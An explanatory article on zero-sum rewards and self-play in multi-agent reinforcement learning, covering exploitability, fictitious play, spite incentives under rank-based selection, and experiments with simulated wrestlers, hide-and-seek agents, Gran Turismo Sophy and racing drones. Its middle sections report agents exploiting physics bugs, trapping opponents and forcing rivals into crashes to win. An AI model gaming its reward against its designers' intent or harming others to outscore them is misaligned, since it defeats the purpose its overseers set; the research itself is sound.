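# Zero-sum competition as a training pressure in multi-agent reinforcement learning

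## What a zero-sum reward is and how it shapes learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn in a shared setting where each agent's actions affect the others. At every step, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, which is now usually a neural network. The designers write the rule for calculating rewards but don't tell the agent which actions are good. The agent tries different actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward by making actions that preceded a high reward more likely.

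A zero-sum reward gives an agent more only when another agent gets less, as in chess, poker or a scramble for the last of the food. Other reward rules let all the agents do well together. Under a zero-sum reward, the algorithm reinforces whatever beats the other side, so an action that makes the opponent play worse can count for just as much as one that makes the agent play better.

### Zero-sum rewards and fixed pools

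A game is zero-sum if the players' rewards add up to zero however they play. Chess with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw is an example. If the rewards always add up to some other fixed number, the game is constant-sum, and the difference is cosmetic. Suppose $n$ agents divide a pool of size $R$, and agent $i$ gets $r_i$. Subtract an equal share from each:

$$\tilde r_i = r_i - \frac{R}{n}, \qquad \sum_i \tilde r_i = R - n\cdot\frac{R}{n} = 0.$$

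If four robots collect 6, 3, 2 and 1 of 12 units of food, subtracting the average of 3 gives them scores of +3, 0, −1 and −2. Each robot loses the same 3 points whatever it does, so its best policy does not change.

All this requires $R$ to be fixed, but the size of many limited resources depends on how the agents behave. Robots that fight may spill the food, and foragers that leave some plants standing may find more later. Everyone can then gain or lose together. Subtracting the average from each share still makes the results add up to zero, but it now changes the game, because an agent that enlarges the pool equally for everybody gets nothing for it.

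Training rewards are often only approximately zero-sum. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to wrestle. The winner received +1000 and the loser −1000, but both received −1000 for a draw. The rewards sum to zero when one wrestler wins but to −2000 in a draw, which gives the opponents a shared interest in avoiding a draw.

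### The self-play loop

An agent trained on a zero-sum reward needs opponents, and the easiest source is the agent itself. In self-play, the agent trains against current or past copies of itself.

1. Start with a network whose weights are random, or come from an earlier model.
2. Pick an opponent: the latest copy of the network, or one saved earlier.
3. Play a batch of games and record the observations, actions and rewards. Bansal and colleagues collected 409,600 samples per round.
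4. Adjust the weights so that actions with better-than-expected results become more likely and the rest less likely.
5. Save the new version as a possible opponent and return to step 2.

The choice of opponent in step 2 strongly affects learning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish vanilla self-play, where the opponent is always the latest version, from fictitious self-play, where the opponent is drawn with equal probability from all earlier versions. When Bansal and colleagues used only the latest opponent, one agent gained an early lead and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable and produced more robust policies.

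Self-play is attractive because it adjusts difficulty automatically. A beginner faces another beginner, and the opponent improves as the agent does. However, an agent that plays its own latest copy in a symmetric zero-sum game earns zero on average throughout training, so we cannot tell from its reward alone whether it is improving.

Whether self-play exposes an agent's weaknesses depends on the reward. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that self-play in zero-sum games keeps pushing agents toward new attacks, which expose flaws that further training can repair. In cooperative games, a partner's flaw reduces both players' reward, so the agents learn to avoid triggering it. The flaw remains, and the resulting policies are brittle with unfamiliar partners.

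### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

The training reward is a poor measure of progress, so another is needed, and game theory provides one. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent policy. Two policies form an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. Write $A$ for the table of player 1's payoffs, and $p$ and $q$ for the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose their actions. His minimax theorem is

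$$\max_p \min_q \; p^\top A q \;=\; \min_q \max_p \; p^\top A q.$$

On the left side of the equation, player 1 commits to a mixture and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. On the right, player 2 commits first. The two sides are equal, so a player who chooses the right mixture loses nothing by announcing it. That mixture guarantees the same minimum average result against any opponent, including one who knows the probabilities.

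Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. Let $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be player 1's expected reward when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}.$$

The first term is what a best-responding opponent wins as player 1. The second, including its minus sign, is what such an opponent wins as player 2, and halving the total averages over the two seats. At an equilibrium the result is zero, so an opponent who plays each seat half the time can at best break even on average. Zero exploitability guarantees only this worst case, and a strategy that achieves it may not win as much as possible against a weak player.

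### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

In rock-paper-scissors, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, an agent that always plays rock has exploitability 1, the worst possible, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every game. An agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has exploitability 0.25, because the same opponent wins half the games and loses a quarter. Only an agent that plays each move a third of the time has exploitability 0.

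If the first version always plays rock and each new version is the best response to the one before, version 2 always plays paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, so the win rate against the previous version always looks perfect, even though version 3,001 is identical to version 1 and exploitability stays at 1. The game is non-transitive because paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors does not beat rock. Larger games such as StarCraft II have cycles too, which is one reason designers sometimes replace plain self-play with a league of varied opponents.

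Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, breaks the cycle by having each player best-respond to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works through the case in which players choose rock before paper and paper before scissors when moves are equally good. Both players play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. The runs lengthen because each has to outweigh a longer history before the best response changes. After $9k^2$ rounds, the counts of rock, paper and scissors are $3k^2-2k$, $3k^2$ and $3k^2+2k$, and a best response to this average play wins $2/(9k)$ per game.

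| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.222 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.111 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.002 |

The shares approach one third each only when averaged over the rounds. At round 900, each player has just played scissors 59 times in a row, and an opponent could beat that current policy every time with rock. Anyone who wants the safe policy has to build and play the mixture of past versions.

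Convergence can also be very slow. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. In the example above, halving the exploitability takes four times as many rounds, and in 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play never does worse than this square-root rate. Wang disproved the conjecture with a ten-action game in which ties don't matter after the first move. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then showed that no single polynomial rate holds for every game. For each whole number $k \geq 2$, it constructs a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions in which exploitability after $t$ rounds shrinks only like $t^{-1/k}$. In the 76-action game ($k=8$), halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds. The rate can also depend on how ties are broken. For rock-paper-scissors,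 *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gives a different tie-breaking rule under which the error falls in proportion to $1/t$, much faster than in the table.

Researchers cannot compute an exact best response with neural networks, so they approximate one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) builds on fictitious self-play, which uses reinforcement learning to find the approximate best response and supervised learning (training a network to copy recorded behaviour) to represent the average strategy.

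This machinery may not be as necessary as it once seemed. Rudolph and colleagues carried out 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves, and computed exploitability exactly. Methods built on fictitious play and its relatives did not beat ordinary policy-gradient self-play, the kind in step 4 of the loop, once it had good settings, including a larger bonus for randomness than single-agent problems usually need. Four of the five games resemble one another and each run stopped at ten million steps, so the finding may not carry over to other games or longer training. Still, it suggests that the endless cycle is a risk of poorly tuned self-play and that enough enforced randomness can often prevent it.

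### Markov games and a first soccer match

In 1994, Michael Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* brought to reinforcement learning a model of games that, unlike rock-paper-scissors, unfold over time. The model has states, a set of actions for each agent, and rewards and next states that depend on what all the agents do. Littman considered only two players with exactly opposed rewards. He later wrote in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that mathematicians had known the model since 1953 as "stochastic games". He had expected to move on quickly to games that are not zero-sum, but found them so subtle that he came to doubt whether anyone could meaningfully solve them in general.

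Littman compared two algorithms on a soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. Two players move one square at a time or stand still, and a player who runs into the other loses the ball. A defender who knows an attacker's fixed plan can block it forever, so a good attacker has to randomise. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest value. Littman's own algorithm, minimax-Q, estimates a value for each pair of actions, one per player. It treats every state as a small matrix game like rock-paper-scissors and chooses actions with the probabilities that give the best worst-case result. He trained each algorithm once against a random mover and once against another learner using the same algorithm.

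All four policies won more than 99% of their games against a random mover. The Q-learner trained against another Q-learner also won 76% against a hand-written opponent, the best result of the four, which Littman attributed to luck. He then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The two Q-learned policies won no games, while the minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5%, short of the even score that a fully converged policy would reach. A high win rate against familiar opponents was therefore almost no guide to how a policy would do against an opponent trained to beat it. The minimax-Q policies' caution did make them slower against the random mover. They finished 6,500 and 7,200 games in the time that the Q-learner trained against that mover finished 11,300.

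### Which rivals an agent can harm

In soccer and rock-paper-scissors, the agent's rival is an opponent in the same episode (one run of the game from start to finish). The agent can block the opponent, deceive it or take what the opponent needs, and the damage immediately affects the agent's reward.

Designers can also let a population of agents play and then keep, copy or reward those that rank highest. The ranking may leave little room for cooperation even if the game itself leaves plenty. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. In his version, a player can occasionally remove 100 points from its opponent's score without losing any points itself or being detected. A player rewarded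 for its own points has no reason to do this, but one rewarded for its rank always does, and would even give up a few points for the chance, since the opponent may drop below it in the table.

A counterfactual rival is one that the agent must outscore but never meets. If developers draw several answers to one question from the same language model and reward each for beating the group's average, every answer has rivals, but none can make another worse. Oesterheld's remedy for tournaments also keeps rivals apart. It splits the entrants at random into groups A and B, has A play only against B, and ranks the members of A only against one another. Members of A still compete with each other, but none can affect another's score. The drawback is that each entrant faces a smaller sample of opponents.

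A ranking can cause other problems even when entrants cannot harm one another. If only the top places earn a reward, an entrant may do better with a 10% chance of scoring 100 points and a 90% chance of scoring zero than with a reliable 90 points that places it between tenth and twentieth.

### When it pays to lose one point so that a rival loses three

Suppose $n$ agents play together, and one of them can pay 1 point to make a single rival lose 3. Its relative reward is its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. Its own payoff falls by 1. The others' average falls by 3 divided among $n-1$ agents. The net change is

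$$\Delta = -1 + \frac{3}{n-1},$$

which is +2 with two agents, +0.5 with three, zero with four and −0.25 with five. Under absolute reward, where only the agent's own payoff counts, the change is −1 for any number of agents, and the act never pays. (That assumes the loss brings no later return, such as food that the weakened rival leaves behind.) In points the act is pure waste, since 4 vanish and nobody gains any. The relative scoring is what makes it profitable.

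More generally, giving up $c$ points to reduce one rival's score by $h$ is worthwhile when $h/(n-1)$ exceeds $c$. The incentive to harm a single rival is therefore weaker in large groups. But if giving up the same 1 point reduced every rival's score by 3, their average would fall by 3 and the player would gain 2 points relative to them in a group of any size. Harming a rival without giving up any points is always at least slightly beneficial. Group size can also matter less when the prize depends on rank. Oesterheld notes that if only two entrants have a realistic chance of first place and can recognise each other, their encounters are in effect zero-sum however many others take part.

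The same arithmetic discourages agents from helping rivals. If an action earns the agent 1 point and a single rival 3 points, both gain points, but the agent's relative reward falls in a group of two or three.

This structure appeared in evolutionary biology before it was used to train neural networks. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extends the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which resists invasion by mutants, from infinite to finite populations. In a finite population, players of such a strategy act as if each were maximising its own payoff minus the average of the others', because a mutant that hurts its neighbours more than itself can still spread.

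In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) apply the point to machine learning. If designers keep whichever agent has the highest score, an agent can raise its chance of being kept by harming the others. They worry that this might select for spite, an intrinsic desire for others to do worse. We can't tell from the calculation above whether it would, since an agent may learn to harm others only because doing so is rewarded. When candidate models interact with one another, they propose selecting on absolute performance, which removes the score advantage of harming others whether or not the agent is spiteful.

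## Simulated wrestlers, hide-and-seek players and racers

A wrestler or a racing car shares a space with its opponent, so it can win by moving well or by getting in the opponent's way. Experiments with simulated bodies show fairly directly what behavior a reward for winning produces and how well self-play keeps practice at the right difficulty.

### Four contests and a temporary reward

Bansal and colleagues set up four contests, including the sumo match. They used two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" with eight powered joints and a humanoid with 17. In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and each tries to be the first to reach a goal on the opposite side. You Shall Not Pass uses the same world, but one agent only has to stop the other. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out.

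The other three contests kept sumo's rewards of +1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss, with some adjustments. If neither runner reached its target, both counted as losers. A blocker that stopped its opponent but was not standing at the end got nothing. A goalkeeper that prevented a goal got an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for staying on its feet, because the researchers found that these bonuses made the defending look more realistic.

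A reward that arrives only at the end of a match is of little use to a body that cannot yet stand, since it will almost never win by accident. The researchers therefore began with a second reward, paid at every step, for basics such as staying upright, moving forward and getting closer to the goal. At step $t$ of a match that ends at step $T$, the agent received

$$r_t=\alpha_t s_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R,$$

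where $s_t$ is the reward for basics, $R$ is the result of the match, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last step and 0 before it. The weight $\alpha_t$ fell steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. That was typically 10–15% of a run. For the rest, the agents learned from the result alone.

Much of what the agents learned worked by making the opponent fail. Ants used their legs to topple each other. Humanoid blockers raised a hand to block runners, and the runners learned to duck. Some sumo humanoids knocked opponents down with their heads. In another run, one wrestler learned to charge and the other learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper. The reward contained no term for any of these moves, and different random starting points often led to different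 styles.

### Does an equal rival supply the curriculum?

In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of training tasks that get harder as the learner improves. Bansal and colleagues argue that self-play automatically provides a perfect curriculum, even when the rules of the game are simple, but their experiments support a weaker claim.

Two humanoids that cannot stand are evenly matched but learn almost nothing from each other, so the researchers found the temporary reward for basic skills crucial. To check whether this reward, rather than competition, explained the final skills, they trained some agents that kept it throughout and played them against agents that had lost it. The agents that had lost it won clearly. Among those that kept it, sumo wrestlers merely stood and moved towards the centre of the ring, goalkeepers stood without defending, and kickers carried the ball towards the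 goal, where a properly trained goalkeeper easily stopped them. This is good evidence for rewarding only the result once agents can move, but it reveals little about how much the rival contributed, because both groups had trained against rivals.

A more direct test varied the opponents. Training only against the latest version, the closest match, worked worst, though it should have worked best if evenly matched opponents were what mattered. The table gives each sumo agent's average win rate against agents trained with the other three rules. Draws count as neither wins nor losses.

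| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions so far | 35% | 50% |

The researchers suggest that an ant making random moves in a small ring is still a useful opponent, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. On this evidence, a good training opponent has to be able to put up some resistance, and opponents should be varied, but they don't need to match the learner's skill.

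After very long training, agents specialised against their own opponent and did poorly against others. Training three humanoids as a pool, each meeting the others and their past versions, produced a stronger wrestler than training one alone, though it made little difference for ants. In Kick and Defend, kickers never learned to shoot if the starting positions varied widely from the beginning, and learned to shoot from only one spot if the positions never varied. The researchers solved this with an ordinary hand-designed curriculum that gradually widened the variation.

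Some of the skill carried over when the researchers put a sumo agent in wind, which it had never encountered and could not observe. At the weakest force, it lasted an average of 372 out of 500 possible steps, against 179 for an agent trained only to walk. At the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. The test favors the sumo agent, because being shoved by an opponent is close to ideal practice for withstanding wind. Other researchers later trained adversaries that beat the published humanoids.

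### Hide-and-seek and its six stages

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), most of them at OpenAI, trained competing agents for much longer and in a world with more objects to use. In their game, one to three hiders face one to three seekers in an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and neither team receives any reward.

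After that, each hider gets +1 when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker gets the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside the play area gets −10. Agents get no direct reward for handling boxes or ramps. Because teammates share the reward, a well-hidden agent still gets −1 if a seeker can see its partner. This gives teammates a reason to cooperate, as in simulated team soccer. Hiders often fetched separate boxes to build a shared shelter.

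The same network controlled every agent on both sides, choosing each agent's actions based on what that agent observed. Play went through six stages over hundreds of millions of games.

| Stage | Who changed | New strategy | Games so far | Expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Running away and chasing | Early | Yes |
| 2 | Hiders | Building a fort of locked boxes | 25 million | Yes |
| 3 | Seekers | Using a ramp to jump into the fort | 100 million | Yes |
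| 4 | Hiders | Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | 110 million | Yes |
| 5 | Seekers | Riding a box to the fort | 380 million | No |
| 6 | Hiders | Locking all the boxes before building | 458 million | No |

The counts are approximate. The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also reported that the first four strategies did not surprise the team. The researchers had thought the fourth would be the last.

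Each new strategy made the other side's old one fail, which gave that side something to learn. The paper calls this series of tasks, which competing agents create for one another, an autocurriculum. Reward did not track the agents' progress well. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

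Hide-and-seek supports the curriculum argument better than wrestling does, but again the opponent was only part of the explanation. Without walls, teams of up to three reached four stages, while one-on-one games reached only two, with hiders running away and using boxes as movable shields. Scale also mattered. In a timing experiment, the standard setup took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage, while the same setup with a quarter of the data in each update never reached it. All of these runs had evenly matched rivals, but they differed in whether the world contained anything to discover and whether the training was large enough to discover it.

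The researchers also tried replacing competition with a novelty reward, given to agents for reaching situations they had rarely seen. This worked only when the researchers limited novelty to new box positions. The agents then moved boxes a good deal, but they moved them much less when novelty covered everything they could observe. Competition seems to have a real advantage here because it did not require anyone to decide in advance which objects were interesting, although someone still had to put the boxes and ramps in the environment.

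### How much the skills transferred

Baker and colleagues then gave trained agents five new tasks, with some further training, and compared them with agents that had trained on novelty and agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three:

- finding and locking a box, then returning to the starting point;
- locking four boxes in an order that the agent had to discover;
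- placing boxes on marked sites.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. Their most surprising result was on the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder. Although this is similar to what hiders do in an ordinary game, the hide-and-seek agents finished with the same performance as agents that started from scratch and took slightly longer to reach it.

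Tests of policies saved at different stages gave similar results. On the task of locking a box and returning, a policy from the sixth stage did 20% better than one from the first. On the two building tasks, a policy from the first stage, before any agent had learned to use a tool, did about as well as the later ones. The researchers attribute this to the network storing its skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse. The agents had probably learned to build forts in hide-and-seek without learning a general building skill.

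### Tools, exploits and a trap

Forts and ramps were the sort of tool use the designers hoped to see. Box surfing, their name for riding a box, depended on a detail of how they had programmed movement. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and they could do this even when they were not touching the ground. A seeker could climb a locked ramp onto a box, grip the box and push, and the two would slide across the arena together. In a post about the project, OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

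Other tricks exploited errors in the simulated physics. Packt Hub, a technology news site, listed several from OpenAI's account. Hiders abused the way objects behave on contact to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

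The reward did not distinguish these tricks from proper tool use because, apart from the penalty for leaving, it depended only on whether a seeker had a hider in view. A seeker can turn −1 into +1 by climbing a ramp or by surfing a box, so training reinforces both. Box surfing is an exploit only because the designers did not mean the physics to allow it, and the reward calculation does not include their intentions. The designers had to notice a trick before they could rule it out by changing the reward or the world, as they did with the −10 penalty.

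An opponent provides some protection against exploits, since the hiders eventually stopped the seekers from box surfing. But training pushes the opponent to counter only exploits that reduce its reward, and only where it has the means. Training also doesn't favor legitimate strategies, so the opponent will use exploits of its own if they work.

Unintended strategies can also arise without faulty physics. In a variant of the game, the seekers earned 3 points for each of 50 food pellets they collected, and the hiders' reward was the negative of the seekers'. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion steps of experience, the hiders had instead learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not yet move and wall them in with boxes, which the researchers called "completely surprising". Two hiders pushed the seekers,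 and a third followed at a distance and closed the trap once the other two were clear.

The solution scored very well under the reward, though, because the hiders were rewarded for how little their rivals ate, and a rival that cannot move eats nothing. The designers thought of the task as protecting food, but the hiders got no reward for preserving food in itself. This is the clearest example in these experiments of agents learning to disable their opponents because they could gain only from an opponent's loss.

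### Racing against people

The same problem arises in racing, which has rules about it. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. The agent earned reward mainly for distance covered along the track, with penalties for leaving the course or hitting a wall. This produced superhuman lap times but did not teach the agent to race against opponents. It would learn to follow a fast opponent, because it could collect reward that way without risking a crash.

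The researchers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground to them. This also rewarded the agent for slowing a rival down, and the trained agent could block other cars and disrupt the slipstream of a car behind it.

Human stewards judge contact between cars by its circumstances, including what happens to the cars afterwards, and the researchers could not express those judgements as a formula. When they tried to penalise the agent according to fault, stewards and test drivers found its driving much too aggressive. The researchers settled on a penalty for any collision, whoever caused it, plus extra penalties for kinds that stewards would probably condemn. On the fastest track, simply raising the general penalty made the agent timid. Removing parts of the collision penalties made it much more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards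 judged those versions far too unsportsmanlike.

The choice of training opponents affected the agent's manners as well as its skill. Plain self-play failed because copies of the agent brake at the same points as the agent does. A human may brake a fraction of a second earlier, and an agent that has never encountered this runs into the back of the human's car. Training only against the game's slower built-in drivers made the agent too aggressive, and training against aggressive opponents made it less competitive. In racing, too, the designers had to supply part of the curriculum. They trained the final version against a mixture of opponents and in set situations, such as passing an opponent that always kept to the left, because some skills need an opponent to behave in a way that copies of the agent rarely do.

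In July 2021, four copies of the agent lost a team event to four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers by 86 points to 70. After changes to the network, the training and the opponents used in training, the agents won the October rematch by 104 to 52. The penalties used in training had not removed all unfair contact. In the last race of the rematch, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

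### Drones that race to win

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) compared agents trained with and without a rival under the same reward, which the wrestling experiments never did. They trained pairs of small drones in simulation to fly through a series of gates. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashing and for sharp turning commands, and no direct reward for speed. The contest is not zero-sum, since the drone behind still earns something, but leading earns much more.

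They compared this with three alternatives:

- a drone trained alone on progress, the usual method, which pays for every bit of distance gained towards the next gate;
- a drone trained alone on the competitive reward;
- a pair trained on progress plus a bonus for overtaking.

Each pairing of methods flew 50 simulated races on each of four layouts. On a figure-of-eight track without obstacles, the drone trained to win beat the progress-trained drone in all 50 races. On a more complex track, also without obstacles, it won 42 of 50. Its average win rate over all opponents and layouts was 91%, but the two layouts with obstacles inflate this average. On those, the drone trained alone on progress could not finish a lap, because flying around an obstacle means moving away from the gate and losing reward.

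The drone trained alone on the same competitive reward is the more informative opponent, since it differs only in having had no rival. It was much harder to beat on the figure-of-eight track, where the rival-trained drone won 62% of the races. Pasumarti and colleagues say the rival-trained drone often lost because opponents collided with it or flew erratically. On the complex track with obstacles, the solo drone completed a few laps but none of its 50 three-lap runs, whereas the rival-trained drone could race there. A drone that flies alone is always in the lead, so it has much less incentive to fly faster or keep searching for a better line. Training against a rival therefore seems to help, though how much varies a lot from track to track.

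The drones learned to overtake and block without a reward for either. The winning policy reached 9.9 metres per second while its opponent was still racing, but after the opponent crashed, it slowed to a maximum of 8.7 and took a safer path, since the rewards for leading were no longer in doubt. The reward did not distinguish between flying faster than an opponent and forcing it into a crash. In one race with real drones, the leader flew wide as it entered a gate and forced its opponent to the outside, where the opponent hit the frame.

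The policies flew on real drones without further training, but each real-world comparison consisted of only three races. On the complex track, the drone trained to win won two races against the one trained on progress and drew the third after a collision. On the figure-of-eight, the two had the same average win rate over all opponents. There, the drone trained to win drew all three races against the weakest opponent, which was trained on progress and overtaking and whose unusual flying disrupted its own. It crashed twice while clearly ahead. Like the agent that ran into early-braking humans, it had learned to deal with the kind of rival it trained against.

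### What newer work has added

Several later projects keep the competition but give the agents more help. For example, *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) adds a designed curriculum of smaller games to self-play and applies it to a simpler version of hide-and-seek. Play in this version passes through four stages, from running and chasing to defence against ramps.

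Humanoid fighting has meanwhile moved from simulation to real robots. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Unitree G1 robots to box as a zero-sum game. They report that self-play directly on the robot's 29 joints fails because the robots keep losing their balance before any tactics can develop. They instead recorded professional boxers, trained a controller on about 30 minutes of that motion, and limited the competing policies to movements the controller can produce. Each policy first practised against a stationary opponent, then began a form of fictitious self-play. This preparation takes the place of the temporary reward for basic skills in the 2017 wrestling. It also supports the same point about equal rivals more strongly, since neither robot can learn tactics until it has learned to stand and punch by other means. Restricting the movements also leaves less room for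 physical exploits, though the policies can still use any tactics those movements allow. *X-Box* (2026) extends humanoid boxing across different robot bodies.

The largest change is that strategies appear after far fewer games. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with a pretrained model instead of a network that starts from random weights. One hider prepares the scene and then one seeker takes over. Each sees only a rendered first-person view, acts by writing short programs, and after every round of five games adds lessons to a written playbook for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4, within about 20 games, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, within about 50. The 2019 agents had needed about 25 million games for shelters and 100 million for ramps.

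Chi and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as a straightforward gain in efficiency. The 2019 agents had to discover from scratch that a ramp is useful, though they received the exact positions of the objects in view. The pretrained model already had general knowledge of objects and tools, but had to work out how to use them from images. Competition therefore mainly pushed the model to apply an idea it already had, whereas in the older experiments it had to produce both the idea and the skill.

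## StarCraft II and Go players that are strong but exploitable

The racing cars and drones had trouble with opponents that moved differently from their training partners, and agents that play better than any human can have the same weakness. In 2022, researchers trained a program to play the board game Go that won 97% of its games against KataGo, which plays far better than the best humans, even though amateurs beat the program. Self-play can leave weaknesses like this because an agent that beats its earlier versions has not necessarily improved against other opponents.

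### Skill and cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate general improvement from improvement against particular opponents. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the average reward of agent $v$ against agent $w$. In a transitive game, each agent has a rating $f$, and the difference in ratings gives the result:

$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w).$$

In a cyclic game, each agent's results average zero over the population, so its gains against some opponents equal its losses against others. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest example. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. An agent's rating in the transitive part is its average result against the population.

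Take three agents, A, B and C. Each row below gives one agent's average reward against A, B and C in turn.

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.7&-0.1\\-0.7&0&0.7\\0.1&-0.7&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.2&0.4\\-0.2&0&0.2\\-0.4&-0.2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0&0.5\\0.5&-0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix on the right is the skill part, with ratings of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The second is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.5. A is the best of the three on average and C the worst, but C has a small edge over A. Self-play that starts at A therefore moves to C, the only agent that beats A, and the rating falls from 0.2 to −0.2. It then moves to B and back to A, cycling as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

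Ratings also depend on who is in the population. If we add a second copy of C, B's average rises to 0.175 and A's falls to 0.125, so B now ranks first although no agent has changed. But a safe player, who follows the equilibrium, would still play A and C, originally the highest- and lowest-rated agents, with probability 7/15 each and B with probability 1/15. The two copies of C would only split C's probability between them.

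### The spinning top

How much cycles matter depends on the game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many styles at that level beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everybody, and wide in the middle. It narrows again near the highest skill levels, where few styles remain and the more skilful player usually wins.

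"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains cycles of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Each player takes half of the board and encodes an identifying number in the order in which it fills 180 points, which gives $\log_2(180!)$, or more than 1,000 bits. Each then reads the other's number, looks up the winner in a fixed table, and resigns if the table lists the other player. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Nobody would play like this, and the proof doesn't show whether strong players form such cycles.

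Czarnecki and colleagues' evidence about strong players comes from samples. For most games, they built about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, including some players that tried to lose. All the real games showed the spinning-top shape, while some games invented for theoretical study did not. However, the Go players used only a three-by-three board. Apart from the StarCraft II players, which came from a trained league, none of the players had learned to beat a particular opponent, so a specialised trick that works only against one strong player would not have appeared.

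Czarnecki and colleagues simulated learning on the same samples. With small populations of training opponents, learning kept cycling. Once the population passed a critical size, learning reached the best strategies in almost every real game. The theory also predicts that stronger starting agents need fewer opponents, because the spinning top is narrower at their level.

### Training against a population

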